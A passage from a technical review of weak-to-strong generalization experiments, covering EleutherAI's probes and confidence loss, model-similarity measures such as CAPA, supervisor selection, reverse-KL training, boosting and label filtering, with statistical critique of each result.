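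The sign test should not overrule the other two. It tests whether the loss helps on more than half of datasets, not whether it helps on average, and a user who cannot tell in advance which datasets will suffer has reason to care about the average. It also gives the most favorable of the three results, so choosing it after seeing the data would be misleading. A standard correction for trying three new losses triples its p-value to .04. If both versions of SciQ were wins, counting them as one dataset would leave 15 wins out of 20 and an uncorrected p of .021.

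With only one run per dataset, it is impossible to tell whether the confidence loss does real harm on a particular dataset or the run happened to go badly. Running several seeds would have helped. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test already account for this chance variation to some extent, because it adds to the spread across datasets. Mallen and Belrose later used three seeds with the same model pair and found the loss "not particularly effective".

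A weak result at this size is consistent with the 2023 paper because, by EleutherAI's size estimate, the pair falls in a region of OpenAI's plot where the confidence loss had little effect.

### Probes on the student's activations

The remaining experiments either skip fine-tuning or use a simpler model to improve the labels before fine-tuning. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The team fitted probes to activations from layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B before it was fine-tuned, with the supervisor's predictions as labels.

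The nearest-neighbor probe finds the 50 training examples whose activations are most similar to those of a new example, and bases its prediction on their weak labels. This can correct for errors scattered among the labels. If each weak label independently had a 70% chance of being right and all 50 neighbors shared the same correct answer, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But real supervisors tend to make the same mistake on similar questions, so many of the neighbors' labels can be wrong at once.

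The second probe, logistic regression, calculates a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe simple. Using more neighbors in the first probe or a larger penalty in the second should make the probe rely more on patterns prominent in the activations and less on individual weak labels. EleutherAI hoped these patterns would match the intended task.

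The team put the probes to three uses:

- **Prediction.** The probe answers the test questions itself, with no fine-tuned student.
- **Relabeling.** The probe replaces the supervisor's labels on the strong training set, and the student trains on the replacements.
- **Filtering.** The team removes the 10% of training examples on which the probe and the supervisor disagree most, and the student trains on the rest.

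All three did poorly compared with the basic method. They sometimes beat the ordinary student on a dataset, but they did badly on many others, and the team left a few PGR values off the graph because they were so low.

Even in the best case, filtering could help only to a limited extent. If 30 of every 100 weak labels are wrong and the filter removes 10 of those, 20 of the remaining 90 are still wrong, or 22%. A poor probe will also remove correct labels, probably on the harder questions, where they would help the student most.

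The team also tried filtering with TopoFilter, which appears to come from *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* (2020). It connects examples that have the same label and similar activations, keeps the largest connected group, and then removes remaining outliers. On seven datasets, keeping only the largest group removed more than 10% of the examples, so the student had a different amount of data left in those runs than in the other filtering experiments.

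Poorly chosen settings don't seem to explain the failures. The team varied the number of neighbors, the logistic regression penalty and the layer, comparing each probe's AUC with that of the weak labels. On most datasets the nearest-neighbor probe got steadily worse with more than 50 neighbors, although on some it gradually improved. Logistic regression worked best near the penalty already chosen, "when it works at all", and middle layers were slightly better than early or late ones. The team judged the settings using correct answers, which wouldn't be available in the real problem, and still found nothing clearly better.

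### Had the student already given everything it knew?

EleutherAI suggests that the basic method "may already be close to eliciting everything the strong model 'knows' about these tasks". On this view, the interventions failed because there was little knowledge left to elicit. The ceiling might still score higher, because training on correct labels can teach the student things it did not know.

The failures are consistent with that view but support it only weakly, since the methods may have been poor. Other experiments suggest that some knowledge does remain unused. On the original text datasets, Burns and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point with correct answers raised PGR by about 10 points over choosing it with weak labels. Those students never trained on the correct answers, so at some point during training they were noticeably better than the versions the researchers kept.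 When the gap between teacher and student was large, the confidence loss reduced the benefit of ideal stopping from 15 points to about 5. EleutherAI's default includes that loss, so its students may have had less to gain from further changes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* provides a more direct comparison. It ran EleutherAI's code with the confidence loss on 12 newer model pairs and 15 datasets. On average, the students scored 3.3 percentage points above their supervisors, and the ceilings scored 7.1 points above them. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. The students also correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling got right. The ceiling may have answered some of the other 28.1% using knowledge it gained from correct labels, as EleutherAI's reading allows. But that share still leaves more room for better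 methods than the phrase "close to eliciting everything" implies.

The team's second conclusion is easier to defend. Because results differ so much between datasets, anyone using weak-to-strong training would need a validation set with labels more reliable than the supervisor's. A validation set labeled by the supervisor would count copied errors as correct. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that copies it perfectly would score 100% on that set, while a student that is always right would score only 70%.

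A set of trusted answers need not be large. If two training methods differ by 3 points of accuracy and their students give different answers to 10% of the questions, about 440 trusted answers would make the difference twice its standard error. But even a few hundred are hard to obtain when people cannot judge the task reliably, which is the situation the original experiment was meant to imitate. For this reason, EleutherAI says that weak-to-strong generalization is not by itself a complete solution to scalable oversight.

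The team also cautions that its negative results may not hold for larger models, noting that the confidence loss became much more effective in OpenAI's experiments as the student grew. OpenAI did not run comparable tests of the other interventions at that scale in the 2023 paper, so their value for larger students is unknown.

### The w2s library

The team released its code as a library called w2s, which covers many more text datasets than OpenAI's public code. Users can repeat each experiment in the post by changing command-line options for the loss, the number of strong-to-strong rounds, and the type and use of a probe. The default is LoRA at rank 8 with the confidence loss, so anyone who wants naive fine-tuning has to select plain cross-entropy.

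For each run, the library saves the student's accuracy and AUC, so users can calculate PGR from either. It stores the supervisor's predictions, the activations, and the supervisor and ceiling scores in a shared folder for later runs to reuse. This saves computing time and ensures that every method is compared using the same supervisor and ceiling, but it also means that one unlucky ceiling run affects the PGR of all of them. Users who change either model or the way the supervisor is trained should choose a new folder, because otherwise the library may combine new students with old scores.

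The documentation also describes full fine-tuning without LoRA as "somewhat untested". It notes that for model families other than Llama, Mistral and Qwen, users must specify which parts of the network LoRA should adapt. Llama 3 requires an access request, so new users cannot run the default pair until they have access.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* ran a similar experiment with 10,000 training examples per dataset, split randomly between supervisor and student, plus 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. At 75% accuracy, 5,000 test questions give each score a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, less than half that of the GPT-2 rerun.

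## Results across many pairs of models

EleutherAI's positive results all came from one supervisor and one student, so the gain might have been specific to that pair. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested this by pairing each of four supervisors with each of three students. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the student fixed and changed the supervisor up to 150 times.

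### Twelve pairs on fifteen datasets

The four supervisors in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* have between one and three billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2 2B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Microsoft's Phi-2. The students are Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every supervisor taught every student on 15 of the original text datasets, which makes 180 training runs. (The paper's list of models gives the Meta supervisor as the 1B version, but its detailed results name the 3B version, and the team says it discarded the 1B.)

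The team reused EleutherAI's code and training settings, including the confidence loss. The study shows whether the gain holds for other models, but because it is not an independent implementation, a flaw in the shared code could affect both sets of results. The study also did not test naive fine-tuning.

| Model | Average accuracy | Points above the initial student |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 75.1% | 0 |
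| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Usual strong ceiling | 86.3% | 11.2 |
| Supervisor and ceiling combined | 89.2% | 14.1 |

The initial student is the strong model with only a small output layer trained for the task. On all 15 datasets, the students' average performance across the 12 pairs was above their supervisors' and below the usual ceiling. This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on EleutherAI's choice of models.

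The 12 pairs leave out three other supervisors (SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) that the team tried with the same students. The team dropped them because some students ended up less accurate than they started, which it attributed to the supervisors being less accurate than the initial students. Those students may still have beaten their supervisors, so the dropped runs don't necessarily contradict the basic effect. But the averages in the table cover only supervisors that were more accurate than the initial students.

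EleutherAI's supervisor and student came from different developers, and another model family's errors might be harder for a student to copy. The study's detailed results don't suggest that this matters much. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling got right, students in the nine pairs made up of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models answered 72.6% correctly when the supervisor came from their own family, and 72.8% when it came from another.

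### The argument for a higher ceiling

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* argues that the usual strong ceiling is too low, because a supervisor may have knowledge that the strong model lacks. It proposes counting a question as correct if either the supervisor or the ceiling model answers it correctly, which raises the ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2%.

With the higher ceiling, the study's average PGR falls from 0.46 to 0.33:

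PGR with the combined ceiling = (7.4 − 4.1) / (14.1 − 4.1) = 3.3 / 10.0 = 0.33

The students are the same in both cases. Only the figure of 0.46 is comparable with OpenAI's results, which use the ordinary ceiling.

The main evidence that students learn facts from their supervisors comes from test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Students answered 42.2% of these correctly, compared with about 12% of the questions that both models got wrong. The weak labels clearly influenced the students, but the students may have been copying them whether or not they were correct. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling got right, students gave the supervisor's wrong answer 28.1% of the time. If they had followed their supervisors indiscriminately, these two rates should have been about equal. The students may have partly recognized good labels, or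 perhaps the ceiling model makes its errors on questions where the strong model is unsure, and an unsure student follows its labels more readily.

A student is unlikely to reach the combined ceiling. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so the combined score counts every disagreement as a correct answer. To match that score, a student would have to pick the correct model every time the two disagree.

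Combining two models also raises the score when neither has special knowledge. The team found that fine-tuning on a different random half of the data changes about 10% of a model's predictions. If two equally accurate copies of the ceiling model disagreed on 10% of the questions, each would be right on half of those, and combining them would add 5 points. Combining the ceiling with the supervisor added only 2.9 points. The usual ceiling is not a strict maximum, but the combined score is weak evidence of how far a student could exceed it.

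Students copied the supervisor's errors much more often on questions they had trained on. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, students were correct on only 56% of training questions, compared with 71.9% of test questions. This may partly explain why EleutherAI gained so little by having students relabel their own training data.

### CAPA, a measure of shared errors

To study which supervisors and students go well together, the team needed a measure of how similar two models are. Simple agreement is a poor one, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. The team's measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

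CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For yes-or-no questions, the two quantities are

c_obs = average over all questions of [p₁(yes) · p₂(yes) + p₁(no) · p₂(no)]

c_exp = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct answer. The observed agreement is c_obs, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two models with the same a₁ and a₂ but independent errors. With more than two possible answers, the second part of c_exp is smaller, because two models can then give different wrong answers.

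Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and give every answer with full confidence. Then c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and CAPA depends only on how many errors they share.

| Questions both models get wrong | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Using probabilities prevents tiny differences from counting as complete disagreement. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, their firm answers are opposite, but their agreement under CAPA is about 0.5. This refinement added little in the weak-to-strong experiments, where error consistency, an older measure that uses only firm answers, showed much the same pattern.

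### What similarity predicts

The team calculated CAPA for each supervisor and initial student, then compared it with the student's improvement over its initial accuracy. The correlation between CAPA and improvement was −0.85 (p < 0.01), meaning that students tended to gain more when their errors differed more from the supervisor's.

Much of this reflects the supervisor's initial accuracy advantage over the student. After the team controlled for that gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained significant (p < 0.01). Squaring the two correlations shows that similarity accounts for 72% of the variation before the adjustment and 12% of the remaining variation after it.

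Even the smaller correlation may be less certain than its p-value suggests. Similarity hardly varied between pairs of models on the same dataset, so the 180 runs carry less information than 180 independent experiments would. If they amounted to only 15 independent observations, one per dataset, a correlation of −0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.2. The unadjusted correlation of −0.85 would still be highly significant.

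Part of that larger correlation may come from the measures themselves. A student that starts out guessing agrees with its supervisor only by chance, so its CAPA is near 0, and it also has the most room to improve. Adjusting for the accuracy gap removes some, but perhaps not all, of this overlap. The team also acknowledges that its results are correlational. To show that differing errors cause larger gains, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

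If the link is causal, future students could have less to gain, because the team found in a separate analysis of 130 language models that more capable models make more similar errors. But that analysis compared models of roughly equal ability, and the errors of a weak supervisor and a far stronger student might not converge in the same way.

### One student with many supervisors

Similarity depended so much on the dataset that the 12-pair study gives little guidance on choosing a supervisor for a particular task and student. Xue and colleagues examined that choice in three experiments.

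| Strong student | Weak supervisors | Tasks | Part of the student that training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 28 small language models | SciQ, Amazon reviews, CosmosQA | The whole model |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Two ETHICS datasets (justice and commonsense morality) | A linear classifier on top |
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three physical properties of molecules | A linear regression on top |

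NV-Embed-v2, which led a public ranking of embedding models at the time, turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MolBERT does something similar for molecules. The 150 models that supervised MolBERT came in three sizes, with 50 versions of each saved at different points in pretraining, so the researchers could vary size and amount of pretraining separately.

The Qwen-7B experiment is closest to the original design. Xue and colleagues used naive fine-tuning, with ordinary cross-entropy and a single pass over the data. They largely reused OpenAI's public code, a different code base from EleutherAI's. The supervisors have about 60 million to 774 million parameters, roughly a hundredth to a tenth of the student's size.

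They report the student's error on the test set rather than PGR, so their results show how much the choice of supervisor matters, but not how often or by how much students beat their supervisors.

The choice of supervisor did matter, but size did not reliably predict which supervisors would produce better students. In the molecular experiment, some of the smallest supervisors produced better students than some supervisors twice as wide. Xue and colleagues think this is because the smaller ones had trained for longer. Among the smaller of the 28 language models, size correlated poorly with the student's error on all three datasets. This complicates claim (d), which links gains to model size and to the gap between the models. Supervisors can also differ in training data and training time, and those differences can outweigh a moderate difference in size.

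Xue and colleagues predicted the ranking of students much better from the models' internal activations, without using correct labels. Their metric estimates how much the student can represent that the supervisor cannot, because in their theory this is where the student inherits the supervisor's errors. In all three experiments, supervisors with a lower value on this metric tended to produce students that made fewer errors.

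For Qwen-7B, the researchers tried up to 98 combinations of settings for the metric on each dataset and reported the best. Someone without correct labels could not choose settings this way, and doing so could have exaggerated the correlation. But even the worst combination gave a rank correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would mean that the metric ranked all the students correctly. With 28 supervisors, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The metric is evidently useful for narrowing down a list of supervisors, but not for picking the single best one.

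One study associates differences between the models with larger gains and the other associates a mismatch with worse students, but these findings do not necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things. CAPA compares the models' answers, and it varied mainly between tasks. Xue and colleagues' metric compares what the models can represent, in one direction only, and falls as the supervisor becomes more capable. A student may have more to learn on tasks where its errors differ from its supervisor's, and on any one of those tasks it may still learn more from a more capable supervisor.

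### What a single pair can show

An experiment with one supervisor and one student can show that the gain is possible and whether a new training method helps those two models. With enough datasets, it can also show that the gain is not limited to one task.

An experiment with one supervisor and one student cannot show how large the gain usually is, because another supervisor might have produced a noticeably better or worse student from the same data. It also cannot show which of the two models is responsible for a good or bad result. That requires a grid in which each supervisor teaches several students, as in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The table gives averages from that grid for two kinds of test question.

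| Student | Correct when the supervisor is wrong and the ceiling right | Correct when the supervisor is right and the ceiling wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 38.1% |

The Qwen student avoided the most supervisor errors with each of the four supervisors. But it also made the least use of the supervisor's correct answers, so it seems to have been more resistant to its labels in general. A researcher who tested only Qwen might wrongly attribute the student's ability to reject bad labels to the training method. The supervisor also mattered, since every student avoided the fewest errors when Phi-2 supervised it.

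These differences are only a few percentage points, but all the students in the grid have between seven and nine billion parameters, so the 12 pairs cannot show whether gains grow with student size. Xue and colleagues paired Qwen-7B with supervisors that cover a wider range of sizes, but that comparison keeps the student fixed.

### Accurate supervisors and good students

Someone with several possible supervisors would naturally choose the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that this can be the wrong choice, because a student doesn't inherit all of its supervisor's error. They analyze a simplified student that fits the weak labels as closely as it can with a fixed set of features. It reproduces the part of the supervisor's error that those features can express and filters out the rest. In the simplest case,

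student error = error with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

where each error is an average squared error. Suppose the student's error with correct labels would be 0.2. Supervisor A has an error of 2.0, of which the student inherits 10%, and supervisor B has an error of 1.0, of which it inherits 80%. Supervisor B is twice as accurate by this measure, but its student has an error of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, while A's student has an error of only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

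Li and Cai simulated how often accuracy misleads in this way. They generated 2,000 groups of ten artificial supervisors under each of two conditions, then ranked the supervisors in each group by their own accuracy and by their students' accuracy. When the errors pointed in random directions, students inherited a fairly similar share of each supervisor's error, about a quarter, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.70. When the inherited share varied widely between supervisors, the correlation fell to 0.34. Accuracy was still informative, but the most accurate supervisor was often not the one with the best student.

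These simulations used no language models, and Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave like those in the second condition. They chose a distribution in which students often inherit either almost all of a supervisor's error or almost none of it. The 0.34 figure shows what can happen under that assumption and is not an estimate for real models. The analysis also assumes that a student's output is a linear function of its labels, which ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model does not guarantee.

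They also prove that unlabeled data is not always enough to choose a supervisor. In one example, two situations have the same questions and supervisors' predictions, but a student trained by the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor in one situation and much better in the other. Telling the situations apart requires some correct labels, and more candidate supervisors generally require more labels. This is consistent with the label-free predictions of Xue and colleagues, which worked for particular models and datasets but weren't guaranteed to work elsewhere.

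There is some evidence that accuracy is a better guide in practice than the harsher simulation suggests. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) learned during training how much weight to give each of several supervisors, and the more accurate supervisors received more weight.

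## Later tests of the confidence loss and competing methods

The grid of 12 pairs did not include naive fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether the confidence loss improves on that method. Papers that propose new training methods can serve as unplanned replications, because they usually run older methods as baselines. A team has an incentive to tune its own method more carefully than the baselines, but little reason to favor one baseline over another. Of four such papers from 2024 to 2026, two ran both the confidence loss and naive fine-tuning, and two ran only naive fine-tuning.

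### Reversing the loss

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, swapped the roles of supervisor and student in the training loss. The usual loss is equivalent to the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With f for the student's probability of "yes" and f_w for the supervisor's, the two versions are

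forward KL = f_w · log(f_w / f) + (1 − f_w) · log((1 − f_w) / (1 − f))

reverse KL = f · log(f / f_w) + (1 − f) · log((1 − f) / (1 − f_w))

Forward KL differs from cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the weak label exactly, so reverse KL still rewards copying. The two differ in how strongly they pull the student toward the weak label when its prediction differs from that label. The table shows the pull toward "no" when the weak label is 0.2, again measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds.

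| Student's probability of "yes" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

With reverse KL, labels that contradict the student's prediction have little effect on training, but only when the student is very confident. EleutherAI's confidence window worked similarly but excluded the examples on which the student was confident, and it was not convincingly better than cross-entropy.

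Yao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reverse KL. If training changes only the student's last layer, and that layer can express the correct answers, then

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

Under the team's assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The team notes that these assumptions may fail for large language models trained on limited data.

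Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on reward modeling, the setting with the weakest results in 2023. They used two public collections of paired chatbot responses, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Each provided 4,000 examples for the supervisor, 4,000 for the student and 4,000 for testing. Four sizes of GPT-2 gave six model pairs, and four sizes of Pythia, EleutherAI's open model series, gave six more. All reported results were averaged over three seeds.

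With GPT-2, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of model pair and dataset. With Pythia, the reversed losses won only 7 of 12, which is weak evidence of an advantage, since 12 coin tosses would give at least seven heads 39% of the time. The team suggests that Pythia supervisors produce labels with less noise, which leaves less for the reversed loss to correct. In each family, students trained with reversed losses matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of 12 combinations, so the theoretical guarantee that they would do so did not always hold in practice.

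### The confidence loss against its rivals

Yao and colleagues also tried the confidence loss on the harmlessness data with GPT-2 models. It improved the students slightly, whereas it did not help in OpenAI's reward modeling experiments. But the team used a much milder version of the method, with the weight α set to 0.2 instead of the original 0.5 or 0.75, because it trained on batches of only 16 examples and wanted to limit the instability that the added term causes within a batch.

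Batch size matters because the confidence loss rounds half of the student's predictions in each batch to "yes". Even if half of all correct answers in a dataset are "yes", a random batch of 16 will often contain ten of one answer and six of the other. The loss would then round two predictions to the wrong side, even if the student ranked every example correctly. Across random batches of 16, such a student would have an average of about 1.6 predictions per batch, or 10%, rounded to the wrong side.

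A low weight limits both this damage and the benefit. In the earlier example with a mistaken weak label of 0.2 and a student at 0.6, lowering α from 0.75 to 0.2 lowers the training target from 0.8 to 0.36, so the student moves toward the supervisor's mistake.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, compared more losses on a larger student, Qwen-14B, with GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors. The team built on OpenAI's public code with its default settings and trained for two passes over the data. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 23 to 29 percentage points, similar to the 28 points in OpenAI's best-known result.

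The comparison included the product loss in OpenAI's code, an adaptive loss first proposed for image models, reverse KL, and a loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to forward and reverse KL. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
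| Weak supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 | 89.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Product loss | 81.6 | 61.0 | 73.4 | 89.4 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Adaptive loss | 74.0 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 89.6 | 81.8 | 80.1 |
| Reverse KL | 78.5 | 66.3 | 74.1 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 80.0 | 65.8 | 72.0 | 88.8 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
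| Selective method | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Naive fine-tuning beat the supervisor in all six columns, with PGR between 4% and 46%. This supports claim (a), although the gain on BoolQ with GPT-2 was only one point.

The confidence loss improved on naive fine-tuning in four columns and made no real difference in a fifth. On BoolQ with GPT-2, it lowered the student's score by 3.7 points, leaving the student less accurate than its supervisor. Across the six columns, it raised average PGR from 26% to 32%. In the three GPT-2 columns, it raised PGR by an average of only about 2 points, compared with 30 to 55 in the original experiment. A wide accuracy gap is evidently not enough to produce a gain that large, at least with a student of this size.

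The confidence loss mainly assumes that the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, which may explain why the method failed on BoolQ. Suppose the two disagree on 30% of questions and exactly one is right each time. On SciQ, the naive student's 13.2-point lead over GPT-2 would mean that it was right in 72% of those disagreements. On BoolQ, its 1.0-point lead would mean that it was right in only 52%, so the confidence loss would reinforce almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

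The other columns roughly follow this pattern. The loss tended to help more where the naive student had a larger lead (a correlation of 0.78). Six single runs are not much evidence, but noise in the naive scores would lower this correlation.

The confidence loss may also have performed worse because of its implementation, if the Tongyi team kept the public code's lower final α and the apparent bug in how α increases.

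The ranking of the losses changed with the dataset and supervisor. Excluding the paper's own method, each of the five alternatives to naive fine-tuning ranked first at least once. On SciQ, the adaptive loss was the worst with GPT-2 as the supervisor and the best with Qwen-1.8B. A team that had used only one dataset and one supervisor could have concluded that any of the five was the best.

Reverse KL was the only one of the five to beat naive fine-tuning in every column, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. This is useful support for Yao and colleagues, since another team got the result with a much larger student and different tasks. But the gains are small, and each comes from one reported run.

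These tests and EleutherAI's, in which the confidence loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets, suggest that the loss helps more often than it hurts. The typical benefit is small at the model sizes tried outside OpenAI. None of these student models comes close to GPT-4, so the results don't contradict the large gain that OpenAI reported for it.

### Boosting several supervisors

*EnsemW2S* tries to improve the weak labels rather than change the loss. It combines several supervisors through boosting, an established technique for building an accurate classifier from less accurate ones.

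1. Train a supervisor on examples with correct labels.
2. Give more weight to the examples it got wrong.
3. Train another supervisor with the new weights, and repeat.
4. Combine the supervisors' answers in a weighted vote.

For yes-or-no tasks, a supervisor whose weighted error rate is ε gets a vote of

v = ½ · log((1 − ε) / ε)

An error rate of 30% gives a vote of 0.42, 45% gives 0.10, and 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives zero. For generated text, the team treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate example. It also changes the formula so that a supervisor gets a positive vote if it makes fewer errors than it did before fine-tuning.

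The main test of model size used two datasets and 15 pairs of Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. QuaRTz has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another, and ARC has multiple-choice science questions. The team split each dataset either at random or by difficulty, with easy questions for the supervisors and hard ones for the student. The table compares students taught by the boosted group with students taught by one supervisor.

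| Dataset and split | Runs per pair | Pairs with a gain | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz, random | 1 | 14 of 15 | 1.9 |
| QuaRTz, easy to hard | 1 | 15 of 15 | 1.7 |
| QuaRTz, random | 3 | 15 of 15 | 1.4 |
| QuaRTz, easy to hard | 3 | 13 of 15 | 0.8 |
| ARC, random | 3 | 14 of 15 | 0.4 |
| ARC, easy to hard | 3 | 14 of 15 | 0.5 |

The paper reports the single-run QuaRTz results as relative improvements, which makes them look more impressive. The largest improvement on the easy-to-hard split, 7.8%, is a rise in accuracy from 47.2% to 50.9%, where guessing scores 50%. In all nine pairs with the two smallest supervisors, the student taught by one supervisor scored within a point of 50% on the random split and below 50% on the easy-to-hard split. QuaRTz has 784 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points, about the size of the average gain.

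The repeated runs are better evidence. They show smaller gains on QuaRTz, but the direction is consistent across pairs. Part of the gain may come from how the team chose the number of supervisors. The plots in the 2024 version of *EnsemW2S* show the boosting round that gave the best student. If four students were guessing independently on QuaRTz, the best would score about 1.8 points above their average. The team reports that every later round beat the first, so selection is less likely to be the whole explanation. The 2025 version describes choosing the round on a separate validation set.

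That version also adds newer models that score well above chance. It uses a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to supervise one with 7 billion, and reports no repeated runs.

| Dataset (random split) | Single supervisor | Its student | Boosted supervisors | Their student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| QuaRTz | 81.3% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
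| Math-MC | 61.7% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 65.9% |

Boosting raised the students' accuracy by 2 to 3 points and brought them within a point of the ceiling. But it raised the supervisors' accuracy even more on all three datasets, so the students' lead over their supervisors shrank. On QuaRTz, for example, the lead fell from 3.7 points to 2.9. Boosting seems to improve the labels but not the student's ability to overcome errors in them.

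These students also trained on the supervisors' half of the data, with its correct labels. A student trained on that half alone scored 56.0% on ARC, 83.5% on QuaRTz and 62.9% on Math-MC. So with a single supervisor, the weak labels added at most 1.5 points, and nothing on Math-MC.

A more accurate supervisor did not always improve the student. The GPT-2 pairs with large students that showed no gain on SciQ all came from the easy-to-hard split, and boosting had made their supervisor more accurate. The 2024 version reported an improvement of "up to 14%" across its experiments, while the 2025 abstract gives at most 3.2% for students tested on data like the training data. The 2024 version also calls PGR "not very informative" because the measured values were sometimes extremely large or negative.

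### Choosing which weak labels to use

Another approach is to leave out labels that are probably wrong. EleutherAI's filters failed at this when they learned only from weak labels. Two later methods did better, but both learned from correct labels on other data.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses correct answers from ARC to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions in the batch.

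This method had the highest accuracy in all six columns of the table, averaging 3.1 points above naive fine-tuning. However, the other methods in the table did not use the ARC answers. The team also ran a control in which the student learned the same prediction task from ARC but still trained on every weak label. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the method gained 2.5 points on each of SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, while the control gained 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points respectively. On the first two datasets, most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training on ARC rather than from choosing between labels.

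In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the supervisor's internal activations to judge its labels. They record the activations as the supervisor finishes each answer, then use a dataset with correct labels to train a small neural network to predict from them whether the answer is correct. They then apply the network to the target dataset and train the student on the weak labels with the highest scores.

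They tested three kinds of task. For multiple-choice questions, they trained the network on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and used it to filter labels for five other datasets. For mathematics, they trained it on one set of competition problems, used it to filter answers to another, and tested the students on problems from the AIME competition. For chess, both sets of puzzles came from Lichess. The table shows results for the largest students.

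| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
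| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure "recovery" from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on multiple choice, the supervisor scored 52.6%, so the student would have a PGR of 0.78 before any training and 0.97 after training on random weak labels. Its recovery is 0 before training, by definition, and 0.87 after training on random weak labels, so recovery is the stricter measure here.

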